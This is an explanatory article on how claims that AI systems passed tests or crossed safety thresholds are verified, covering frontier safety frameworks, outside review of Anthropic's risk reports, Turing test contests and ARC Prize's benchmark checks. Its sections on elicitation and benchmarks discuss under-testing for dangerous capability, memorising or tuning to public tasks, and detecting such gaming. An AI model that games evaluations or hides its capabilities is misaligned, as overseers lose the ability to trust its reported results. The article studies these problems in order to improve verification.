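# Who verifies that an AI system has passed a test or crossed a safety threshold

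## What is being claimed when an AI system is said to have passed?

A *pass claim* is a public statement that an AI system has met a stated test or level. Companies, researchers and contest organisers regularly announce that a system has passed a test, matched human experts or become capable enough to be dangerous. Some pass claims concern intelligence in general. In 2014, for example, the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Others concern hazards. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's policy for testing its most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California,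 that evaluates frontier models. Most of these frameworks name levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, so the developer has to decide whether each new model has reached one.

### The four parts of a claim

A complete claim that an AI system has passed includes the system's name, the test, the pass mark, and the person or body declaring the result. Headlines usually omit the test and the pass mark, and even the system's name can mislead.

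In November 2026 Anthropic made two statements, a day apart, about a threshold in its own safety policy concerning AI assistance doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the report accompanying a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had determined the threshold to be met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes both documents, points out that both statements can be true. The first is about a single model, while the second rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, so the "system" in the second statement is something closer to a research programme.

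Even a claim about a single named product can be ambiguous. A developer may have smaller and larger versions of a model, versions that use more or less computing power per answer, and versions with different guardrails for particular customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, calls it an "abstraction error" to test one such version and draw a conclusion about the whole.

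A test may not measure what its name suggests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives two examples. Cybersecurity evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the AI tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden string of text. Success may show an ability to attack real networks, or just skill at puzzles. Likewise, a set of questions about pathogens might measure the ability to build a biological weapon, or just general knowledge of microbiology.

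Thresholds range from numerical scores to qualitative descriptions. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Someone has to judge whether the assistance is meaningful, because there is no score that determines it. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow for differences between models while the science is young. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. Among the frameworks that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, only those of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

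Some safety statements do not have all four parts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement, and she worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before there is anything one could verify. That seems right for loss of control, but less so for a score on a fixed set of questions.

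### Who sets the criterion, who runs the test, who rules

Before anyone can declare a test result, someone must set the criterion, run the test, and rule on the outcome. A candidate for a driving licence does none of these jobs. When a frontier AI model is tested for dangerous capabilities, however, its developer commonly writes the threshold, its staff run the tests, and its management decides what the results mean.

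Provisions in two recent sets of rules, one Californian and one European, leave developers to set their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use and how they assess them, and the European code has each signatory define its own risk tiers.

There is a respectable argument for letting companies set the first thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that most proposed thresholds had come from companies, with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. He did not fault the companies for this, because waiting for thorough research on every threshold might have taken years while the models improved. That is a reason for a developer to set a provisional threshold quickly, but not for the same developer to be the sole judge of whether its model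 has crossed it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends that developers keep an appropriate separation between the teams that build models and the teams that assess them. This should help with unintentional blind spots, but it helps less with pressure from management, since both teams work for the same company, which has a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

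The roles are different in public tests of ability. The test's creator writes the questions and scoring rules, while the AI developer may run the test on its own model and announce the score. Often nobody has set a pass mark. A score of 80% becomes "human-level" only when someone, possibly in the developer's marketing department, decides which humans to compare it with.

### Scores that developers want to be high

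A developer gains from a high score on a mathematics or programming test because customers and investors read it as a sign of quality. It may lose from admitting that the same model could help someone build a weapon, since the admission can lead to expensive safeguards and a later release. We should therefore expect errors to overstate a model's general ability and understate its danger. These errors can occur without anyone lying, because people check a disappointing result harder than a welcome one and stop working when the number looks right.

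Most public claims of ability rest on a *benchmark*, a standardised test whose scores can be compared across models and over time. LAB-Bench, for example, measures how well a model performs practical tasks from biology research. Because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, a published benchmark may end up in the training material, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. One remedy is a *held-out test set*, which the owner keeps from the public and from developers. The owner of a mathematics benchmark might publish ten sample problems and keep two hundred others on its own computers.

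A score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model during a test, which controls its memory, tools and number of attempts. The same model will usually score higher with a harness that lets it run code and submit five answers than with one that accepts a single answer and provides no tools. It is fine to use the more permissive harness, but comparing the resulting score with another model's score under the stricter one leads to an overclaim.

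*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. For instance, when testing what a model knows about pathogens, they may rephrase questions it has refused to answer, because refusing and not knowing produce the same score. Developers have a strong incentive to elicit thoroughly on a programming benchmark, where they want a high score, but an incentive to do less on a weapons test, where a low score makes the model look safer.

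### Dangers that developers want to rule out

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, as of late 2025, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since that would mean building one. Developers instead use indirect measures to argue for a *rule-out*, a finding that the evidence is strong enough to say a model has not crossed a threshold. A developer might reach one by showing that its new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model already judged safe to release.

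When the new model is better than the old one, that argument no longer applies and the developer needs another. The Frontier Model Forum describes two. Experts may identify a bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, and the developer then tests whether the model can get a novice past it. Failing that, the developer can simulate a large part of the threat. Novices attempt a harmless version of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer uses the difference in their success rates to estimate how much the model helps.

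Karnofsky explains why easier tests can provide useful evidence. He imagines a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that fails a much easier test would almost certainly fail the limit eval. A model that passes the easier test may or may not pass the limit eval, so the developer learns only that it can no longer rely on the easier test for reassurance.

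A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can run harder tests, or it can make a *precautionary designation*, which means treating the model as over the threshold because of that uncertainty. For example, a developer whose model answers every biology question in its test suite, but which has not yet run a trial with novices, might apply the stronger safeguards at once and keep testing. The finding can therefore be that the model is below the threshold, that it is above it, or that nobody can say, though the public tends to hear only the first two. Reporting a precautionary designation as proof of danger overstates it. A finding that the model is below the threshold is only as good as the elicitation behind it, and the Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

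Developers usually publish these findings in a *system card*, a report of a model's test results and safety findings that is released with the model. Anthropic stated in one that Mythos 5.2 had not met the research threshold.

Errors usually run in the expected direction, but not in every case, and Anthropic's prospectus is hard to classify. The company's declaration that it had met a safety threshold looks like an admission against interest. But announcing that a model is dangerously capable also tells investors that it is capable, and the prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares. Some of them may welcome the news that AI is speeding up the company's research.

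### Three strengths of verification

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks and concludes that the model is below its cybersecurity threshold. An outsider might verify this in three ways.

An assessor might repeat the test, using the same or a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Repetition can catch errors in the developer's code, a scoring method that favours certain answers, or a result that no longer holds when someone rewords the prompt. It takes a lot of time and computing, so assessors tend to reserve it for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Two properly conducted runs may still differ, because models do not give the same output every time. A repeated test also has the same faults as the original: if the tasks measure puzzle-solving, the second run will too. To avoid those faults,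 she would need a different test of her own.

A reviewer might instead examine the developer's evidence, including unpublished material such as logs, internal scores, the full safety argument and interviews with staff. This can expose a badly designed test or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, though it will miss faults that appear only when someone runs the system. METR (2026) carried out such a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That finding is about the company's argument. A reviewer of evidence can often establish that a conclusion is poorly supported without knowing whether it is true.

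A reviewer who has only the published reasoning can still look for circular arguments and selective use of data, but she cannot know what the developer left out. Anthropic's August risk report shows how much that can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. A reader of the public version could not have seen how close to the threshold the company thought it was. METR, which had the private version and other internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it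 plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The strength of a verification also depends on who is relying on it. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under an agreement that gave the company a *redaction right*, the right to remove information from an outside evaluator's published report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so everyone else could review only METR's published reasoning. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them by saying that the details would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

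All of these claims raise the question of how far the verifier takes the developer's word. An outsider who repeats a test on a model supplied by the developer is trusting that the public will get the same model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that, at all but the lowest of their four levels of assurance, auditors confirm that the deployed model matches the audited one.

### Standing

Which of these an outsider can do depends on her *standing*, a word that covers three different things.

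Legal authority comes from a statute or a court. A body that has it can demand documents or impose a ruling without the developer's agreement. A legal duty on the developer is weaker. For example, a law that requires a company to publish its thresholds does not by itself give anyone else the power to decide that the company has crossed one.

An evaluator's contractual authority comes from the developer's consent and extends only as far as the two sides agree. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic chose both METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit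 that reviewed one chapter of the August risk report, but SecureBio had a lesser agreement and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

Recognised expertise gives a person standing without anyone's permission. Examples are a microbiologist who explains why a pathogen quiz is weak evidence of weapons capability and a statistician who finds an error in a published score. But expertise does not bring access. An expert with no contract or legal power can repeat a test only if the model and the test are both public. Otherwise, the expert has only the published reasoning to assess. Conversely, a regulator may have full power to demand a developer's test logs but no staff who can interpret them.

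## Did any program pass the Turing test, and who decided?

Anyone can hold a Turing test and announce the result. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed it, appointed nobody to decide whether a program had passed and left most of the rules open. Since 1991, a programmer advertising his software, the organisers of a contest and a pair of university researchers have each declared that a program passed. Whether they were right depends partly on what the judges did and partly on which of Turing's sentences one treats as the pass mark.

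### What Turing wrote

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion.

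Taken literally, this compares two error rates and sets no fixed percentage. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 40 of 100 games, a machine would need to fool them in about 40 of 100 to match him. Later in the paper, Turing made the machine's opponent simply a man, and contests since then have asked judges to tell a machine from a person. In that version, people usually say the machine passes if judges do no better than chance.

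The figure that organisers later relied on comes from another part of the paper, where Turing set out his own beliefs. He predicted that in about fifty years a typical interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would have at most a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so Turing was forecasting a respectable performance by about 2000, well short of parity with a person.

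### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for a prize to put the test into practice, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The prize committee, headed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knew that no program then had a chance in an open conversation, so it made the test easier. Each program and each hidden human kept to one topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Through a newspaper advertisement, the committee recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computing. On the day, equipment failures left six programs and only two humans, and the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

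Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won the $1,500 prize, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Three judges mistook one of the two real people for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much about Shakespeare. On average, the judges still ranked both humans above all six programs. Weintraub's program often repeated the judges' words with the pronouns swapped, as ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1965, had done.

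Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win for it. If the topic is whimsy, a nonsensical answer is on topic, so a judge cannot hold it against the program. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after a program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of PARRY and real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, because people expect a paranoid patient to give evasive and disconnected replies.

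Shieber's more basic complaint was that the rules banned awkward questions. Fooling a judge in Turing's game would be evidence of intelligence because she can raise any subject, so the inference fails once her questions are restricted. Shieber also didn't think an annual prize would help the science. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year for the highest flight. A man with springs on his shoes wins, everyone else builds bigger springs, and nobody has time to invent the aerofoil.

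Loebner replied in 1994 that the field needed the competition to measure the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). By the late 1990s the contest had dropped its limits on topics, but programmers still chose characters whose backgrounds could excuse poor answers. *Human-Computer Conversation*, an article on the history of such programs, records that the 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

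Weintraub had advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. Dennett, on the committee's behalf, demanded that he withdraw the claim or face a lawsuit, and Weintraub apparently complied. Critics of later pass claims could write articles and give interviews, but they had no contest whose name they could defend.

### Cleverbot's 59 per cent

In September 2011 Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, claimed that his chatbot Cleverbot had passed the test, or come very close, at a festival in Guwahati, India. According to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), thirty volunteers held four-minute typed conversations, half of them with Cleverbot and half with people.

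The usual account is that 59% of judges thought Cleverbot was human, and 63% thought the real people were. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) says that 1,334 people conversed with the program. But according to Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test*, 1,334 was the number of votes cast by observers, who rated the conversations from 0 to 10 for how human they seemed, with a score above 5 counting as a pass. On that description, 59.3% looks like an average rating. If everyone in an audience gave the program six out of ten, it would score 60% even if nobody believed it was human. The number of votes also makes the evidence look stronger than it was, because the voters were all watching the same few dozen conversations.

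The event measured people and the program on the same scale, which is closer to Turing's question than a fixed pass mark is. Carpenter said that passing showed an ability to imitate intelligence rather than intelligence itself. The Kurzweil Library's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011) quotes Huma Shah, a researcher who ran Turing tests, questioning whether the participants had ever talked to a chatbot before. Three years later, Shah helped organise the contest that led to the most famous claim of a pass.

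### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

That contest took place in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. The University of Reading organised it with RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the regulation of robots. Five chatbots took part, and each of thirty judges played five games, one with each chatbot. In each game, the judge talked for five minutes to the chatbot and a hidden human at the same time, side by side on a screen.

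One of the five, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Ten of the thirty judges failed to identify it as the machine. Communications of the ACM reported from the event that Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading and one of the organisers, announced at the end of the day that it had passed. The next day, the University of Reading declared in a press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a computer had passed the test for the first time.

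The organisers chose the pass mark, ran the games, counted the score sheets and declared that Eugene had passed. The judges only recorded on those sheets what they thought each hidden party was. Some of the press wrongly attributed the decision to the judges. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), for example, relayed a report that "a panel of judges" had determined that Eugene passed.

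In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) explained where the pass mark came from. They quoted Turing's forecast and then restated it "more simply" as a rule that a machine passes if interrogators fail to make the right identification more than 30% of the time. The 30% figure follows from Turing's forecast, but the restatement turned a prediction about the technology of 2000 into a definition of success.

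Shieber himself had also connected the forecast with passing, writing in 1994 that Turing expected computers to pass "at a reasonably sophisticated level" by 2000, and giving the 70% figure as the detail. *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) cites a 1952 discussion in which Turing said that a considerable portion of a jury, none of them experts on machines, must be taken in. Turing attached no number to that phrase, so it cannot be the source of the 30% figure, though a third of a panel might well be a considerable portion.

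It is also unclear whether ten judges were fooled. The score sheet let a judge mark each party as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah describe the ten games as those in which the judge failed to identify Eugene as a machine, which would include games where the judge was unsure. The university, however, announced that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human.

Warwick said that the event "was independently verified". The adjudicator was John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham and former head of the British AI society. According to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, two people from RoboLaw, a partner in the event, supported him. There is no sign that anyone miscounted. An adjudicator in the room can confirm the timing, the procedure and the total, but he has no special authority over whether 30% is the right pass mark, which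 is what critics later attacked.

### What ten out of thirty can show

Suppose that Eugene had a true success rate, the share of such judges it would get past in the long run. Thirty games give only a rough estimate of it. One standard method, the Wilson interval, takes the observed share p = 10/30, the number of games n = 30, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.333 + 0.064 ± 0.180) / 1.128

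The interval runs from 19% to 51%, and the 30% pass mark is well inside it, so the result cannot establish that Eugene's true rate was above the mark. A program with a true rate of exactly 30% would fool ten or more of thirty judges about 41% of the time. One with a true rate of 25%, Eugene's score at a Reading contest in 2008, would do so about 20% of the time.

Eugene passed in London by a single judge. The rule required it to convince more than 30% of the thirty judges, and nine would have been exactly 30%. If one fewer judge had been convinced, the university would have had no pass to announce, and Eugene would have narrowly missed the threshold for a second time, after scoring 29.17% at Bletchley Park in 2012.

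The organisers could answer that the score on the day decides a contest. That is fair enough for awarding a prize, but much less convincing as grounds for declaring a historic milestone, which people take to be about the program rather than its performance on one weekend.

### The objections

Shieber rejected the claim within days. In his view, Turing had in mind judges who could do no better than chance, and these judges had correctly identified Eugene as the machine in about two games out of three. The judges also had only five minutes for both conversations combined. Luke Hunsberger, a Vassar College computer scientist and one of the judges, estimated that a judge might manage four or five exchanges with each party. In the first two transcripts that Warwick and Shah published, the judge sent five or six messages to each side, which is roughly consistent with his estimate.

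Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, made similar points in the university's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He said that the 30% figure was Turing's prediction for the year 2000, not a threshold for passing, and that a serious test would need much longer conversations. He added that Eugene would not have been the first to pass on these terms, since PARRY fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972. This seems to be his weakest point because, by Shieber's account, the psychiatrists were reading transcripts and could not ask PARRY anything.

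Both men objected to the persona. A 13-year-old writing in a foreign language can misunderstand a question or change the subject without arousing suspicion. When one judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, the program refused to answer "such a provocative question". Its co-creator Vladimir Veselov openly said that Eugene could claim to know anything, but that his age made it reasonable for him not to know everything. Shieber considered the persona the same trick that had won the Loebner Prize.

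Still, the persona does not appear to have broken any rule. Turing's game involves deception, and he expected the machine's best strategy to be answering as a man naturally would. One of his sample answers is a wrong sum, given after a thirty-second pause. The organisers had also warned the judges that the hidden humans might include children. The better objection is that such a persona lowers the standard, because the program only has to do what a confused child can do in five minutes of typing.

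### Language models take the test

Chatbots like Eugene relied on stock replies and keywords. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, are far more fluent, and researchers began giving them the test under laboratory conditions. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment in which each judge talked to only one party, human or machine. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. They took real people for human more often than they did GPT-4, so a score just above 50% in this format falls short of parity with people.

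Two members of that team, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, then ran the three-party version. Their study circulated in 2025 and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform and randomly assigned them to be judges or hidden humans. A judge chatted with a human and a program on a split screen for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. Judges could not answer "unsure", so a judge who could not tell the two apart would pick the program half the time.

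The language models played under two sets of instructions. One told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other, the *persona prompt*, told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. With the persona, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. The researchers included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, and judges picked it 23% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 21% of the time.

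Jones and Bergen also repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. This partly answers the complaint about short conversations. The same researchers ran the repeat, so it was not an independent check, but neither Jones nor Bergen was evaluating his own product. The university has also opened a version of the test to the public.

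The two successful models passed in different ways. LLaMa's 56% was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. That result is less impressive if there were few games, because a small enough experiment will fail to distinguish almost any score from chance. Even Eugene's interval just reaches 50%. This caution doesn't apply to GPT-4.5's 73%, which is clearly above half. But judges who choose the machine nearly three times out of four have noticed some difference between the two parties and misread it, so GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a human in the usual sense.

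The persona prompt raises the question of who passed. GPT-4.5 needed a human to tell it what kind of person to be. Bergen made the same point, saying that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. One could reply that the prompt simply elicited an ability the model already had. Both points seem right, so the careful claim is that GPT-4.5 *with this prompt* passed.

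Expert judges might also do better than these did. The undergraduates were slightly harder to fool than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about their own campus. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to believe a witness was human if it made typing errors or did not know something. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and doubted that these traits were the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

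### Disputes about facts and disputes about the criterion

Here are some of the results compared with the two pass marks people have used, 30% (in 2014) and 50% (an even split).

| Program | How often judges took it for human | Over 30%? | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub's program, 1991 | 5 of 10 judges | Yes | Yes |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 10 of 30, counting any who were unsure | Yes | No |
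| ELIZA, five-minute study | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | Yes | Yes |

Even without its persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36%, which beat Eugene's score and would have passed under the rule used at the Royal Society in 2014. Nobody disputes that score, but it counted as a failure in San Diego. The 2014 pass mark was low, only seven points above what ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored with modern judges. Weintraub's program clears both the 2014 and San Diego marks, because the 1991 rules forbade the questions that would have exposed it. A pass mark therefore means little without the rules about time, topics and judges that go with it.

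Some of the disputes were about plain facts. The University of Reading first called Eugene a supercomputer, then corrected its page after critics pointed out that Eugene was an ordinary chatbot. The score sheets would show how many of the ten judges were unsure, and the voting records from Guwahati would show what 59.3% was a percentage of. Turing did not set a 30% pass mark, as anyone can confirm by reading his paper.

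It is a separate question whether 30% would be a reasonable mark, whether five minutes is long enough, and whether a child's persona is fair. Warwick and Shieber agreed that Eugene fooled about a third of the judges, so more careful counting would not have settled their disagreement. They needed to agree on the criterion before the contest.

### A bet with rules

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor did try to agree in advance on what would count as passing. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

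*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the terms. Each man, or his delegate, takes one seat on a committee of three, and the two of them choose a third member who holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. In each trial every judge interviews the computer and all three foils for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The computer must then meet two conditions:

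- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils.

The second condition restores the comparison with real people, which a percentage alone leaves out. The long interviews address the complaint about five-minute chats, and they would make a persona like Eugene's much harder to sustain.

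The terms are not completely fixed. They set out how to choose the judges but do not name them, and they leave the detailed procedures to the committee. Kurzweil and Kapor may amend the rules if they find them inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or at odds with Turing's intent. With only three judges, a program that had an independent one-in-three chance of fooling each judge would meet the first condition in about a quarter of trials. A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. The main protection is that Kurzweil cannot declare victory alone, because Kapor's side has a seat on the committee that runs the test.

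After the 2014 announcement, Kurzweil found Eugene lacking, published a transcript of a conversation with it and did not claim the bet, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims. His verdict deserves some weight because he was the only person who had bet money on a pass. The bet was still open in September 2025, when 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a computer an 85% chance of meeting its terms in time.

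## How does the owner of a benchmark verify a score?

Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their rules for one test, but the owner of a popular benchmark has to apply its rules to dozens of models a year, often while a developer is preparing to announce its own score. One such owner is ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. It runs ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks meant to test whether an AI system can learn something new. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 show a model a few solved examples of a puzzle on coloured grids and ask it to solve another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

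By 2025 companies were quoting ARC-AGI scores at product launches, and start-ups were quoting them to investors. ARC Prize complained that these scores couldn't be compared because they came from different selections of tasks and different prompts. In November 2025 it launched ARC Prize Verified, a programme that counts a score as verified only if it comes from hidden tasks and ARC Prize's own process.

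### From choosing a model to publishing a score

Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize chooses which models to test. To qualify, a commercial provider must take in more than $10 million a month. The rationale is that a company with many paying customers has to build models that work generally, so it has less reason to tune one to a benchmark. This is only partly convincing, because the same companies use benchmark scores in their advertising. Anyone else can post results on a separate Community Leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify them.

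ARC Prize divides its benchmark's tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses for its prize competition. It tests commercial models on a third set, the *semi-private* tasks. A company like OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks there. It therefore requires a *zero-data-retention* agreement, in which the company promises not to store what it receives. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may still leak, so it also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

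ARC Prize then runs the test once. By default, the model has no web search and no tool for running code. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but ARC Prize has not kept to this. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in June that one run had gone over the limit and promised a hard maximum for each game. In September, ARC Prize published twelve runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra along with their costs, which ranged from about $17,000 to $50,000 each. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* meanwhile carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000. Because ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as wrong, enforcing the cap on one model and waiving it for another could change their scores.

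ARC Prize publishes a public model's result within 30 days of finishing the test, and an unreleased model's result within 30 days of its release. AI developers are among ARC Prize's donors, but no sponsor can delay publication. This rule stops a company from hiding a bad score for a model it sells, though the score of a model that is never released may never be published. Developers' launch dates can also limit the testing. ARC Prize tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

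A panel of three academics reviews the methods: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They do not review each result, so a reader who relies on a particular score is relying on ARC Prize's staff. Outsiders can repeat some of the work, because the testing software is open and ARC Prize publishes replays of the games and models' answers to the public tasks, but they cannot repeat the tests that count, which use hidden tasks.

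If ARC Prize suspects a developer of targeting the hidden tasks or manipulating a result, it investigates. After hearing the panel's advice, its board can remove the score, announce the removal, and ban the developer from future tests, permanently if necessary. ARC Prize wants to protect its reputation, as did the Loebner Prize committee when it threatened to sue Joseph Weintraub. It cannot stop a company from testing its own model on the public tasks and advertising the result, and its policy allows this if the company says the score is unverified.

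### Comparing public and hidden scores

The policy gives ARC Prize no right to inspect a developer's computers, so ARC Prize has to look for cheating in the scores. A system that has memorised the public tasks, or whose designers have tuned it to them, should do worse on tasks it has never seen. For open-source submissions, ARC Prize therefore accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the gap in difficulty between the public and semi-private tasks varies from one version to the next.

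ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* published five pairs of ARC-AGI-1 scores in 2024. Here is the 10-point rule applied to them.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Difference in points | Within 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's method | 42% | 43% | 1 | Yes |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | Yes |
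| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | Yes |

The system icecuber won an ARC-AGI competition in 2020. Greenblatt, an engineer at the research organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write many small programs and kept the most promising. Icecuber scored almost the same as Greenblatt's method on the public tasks, but less than half as much on the hidden ones. ARC Prize listed several possible reasons for gaps between public and hidden scores, including small samples, overfitting to the public examples and an easier public set. An easier public set cannot fully explain icecuber's gap unless it made no difference to Greenblatt's method.

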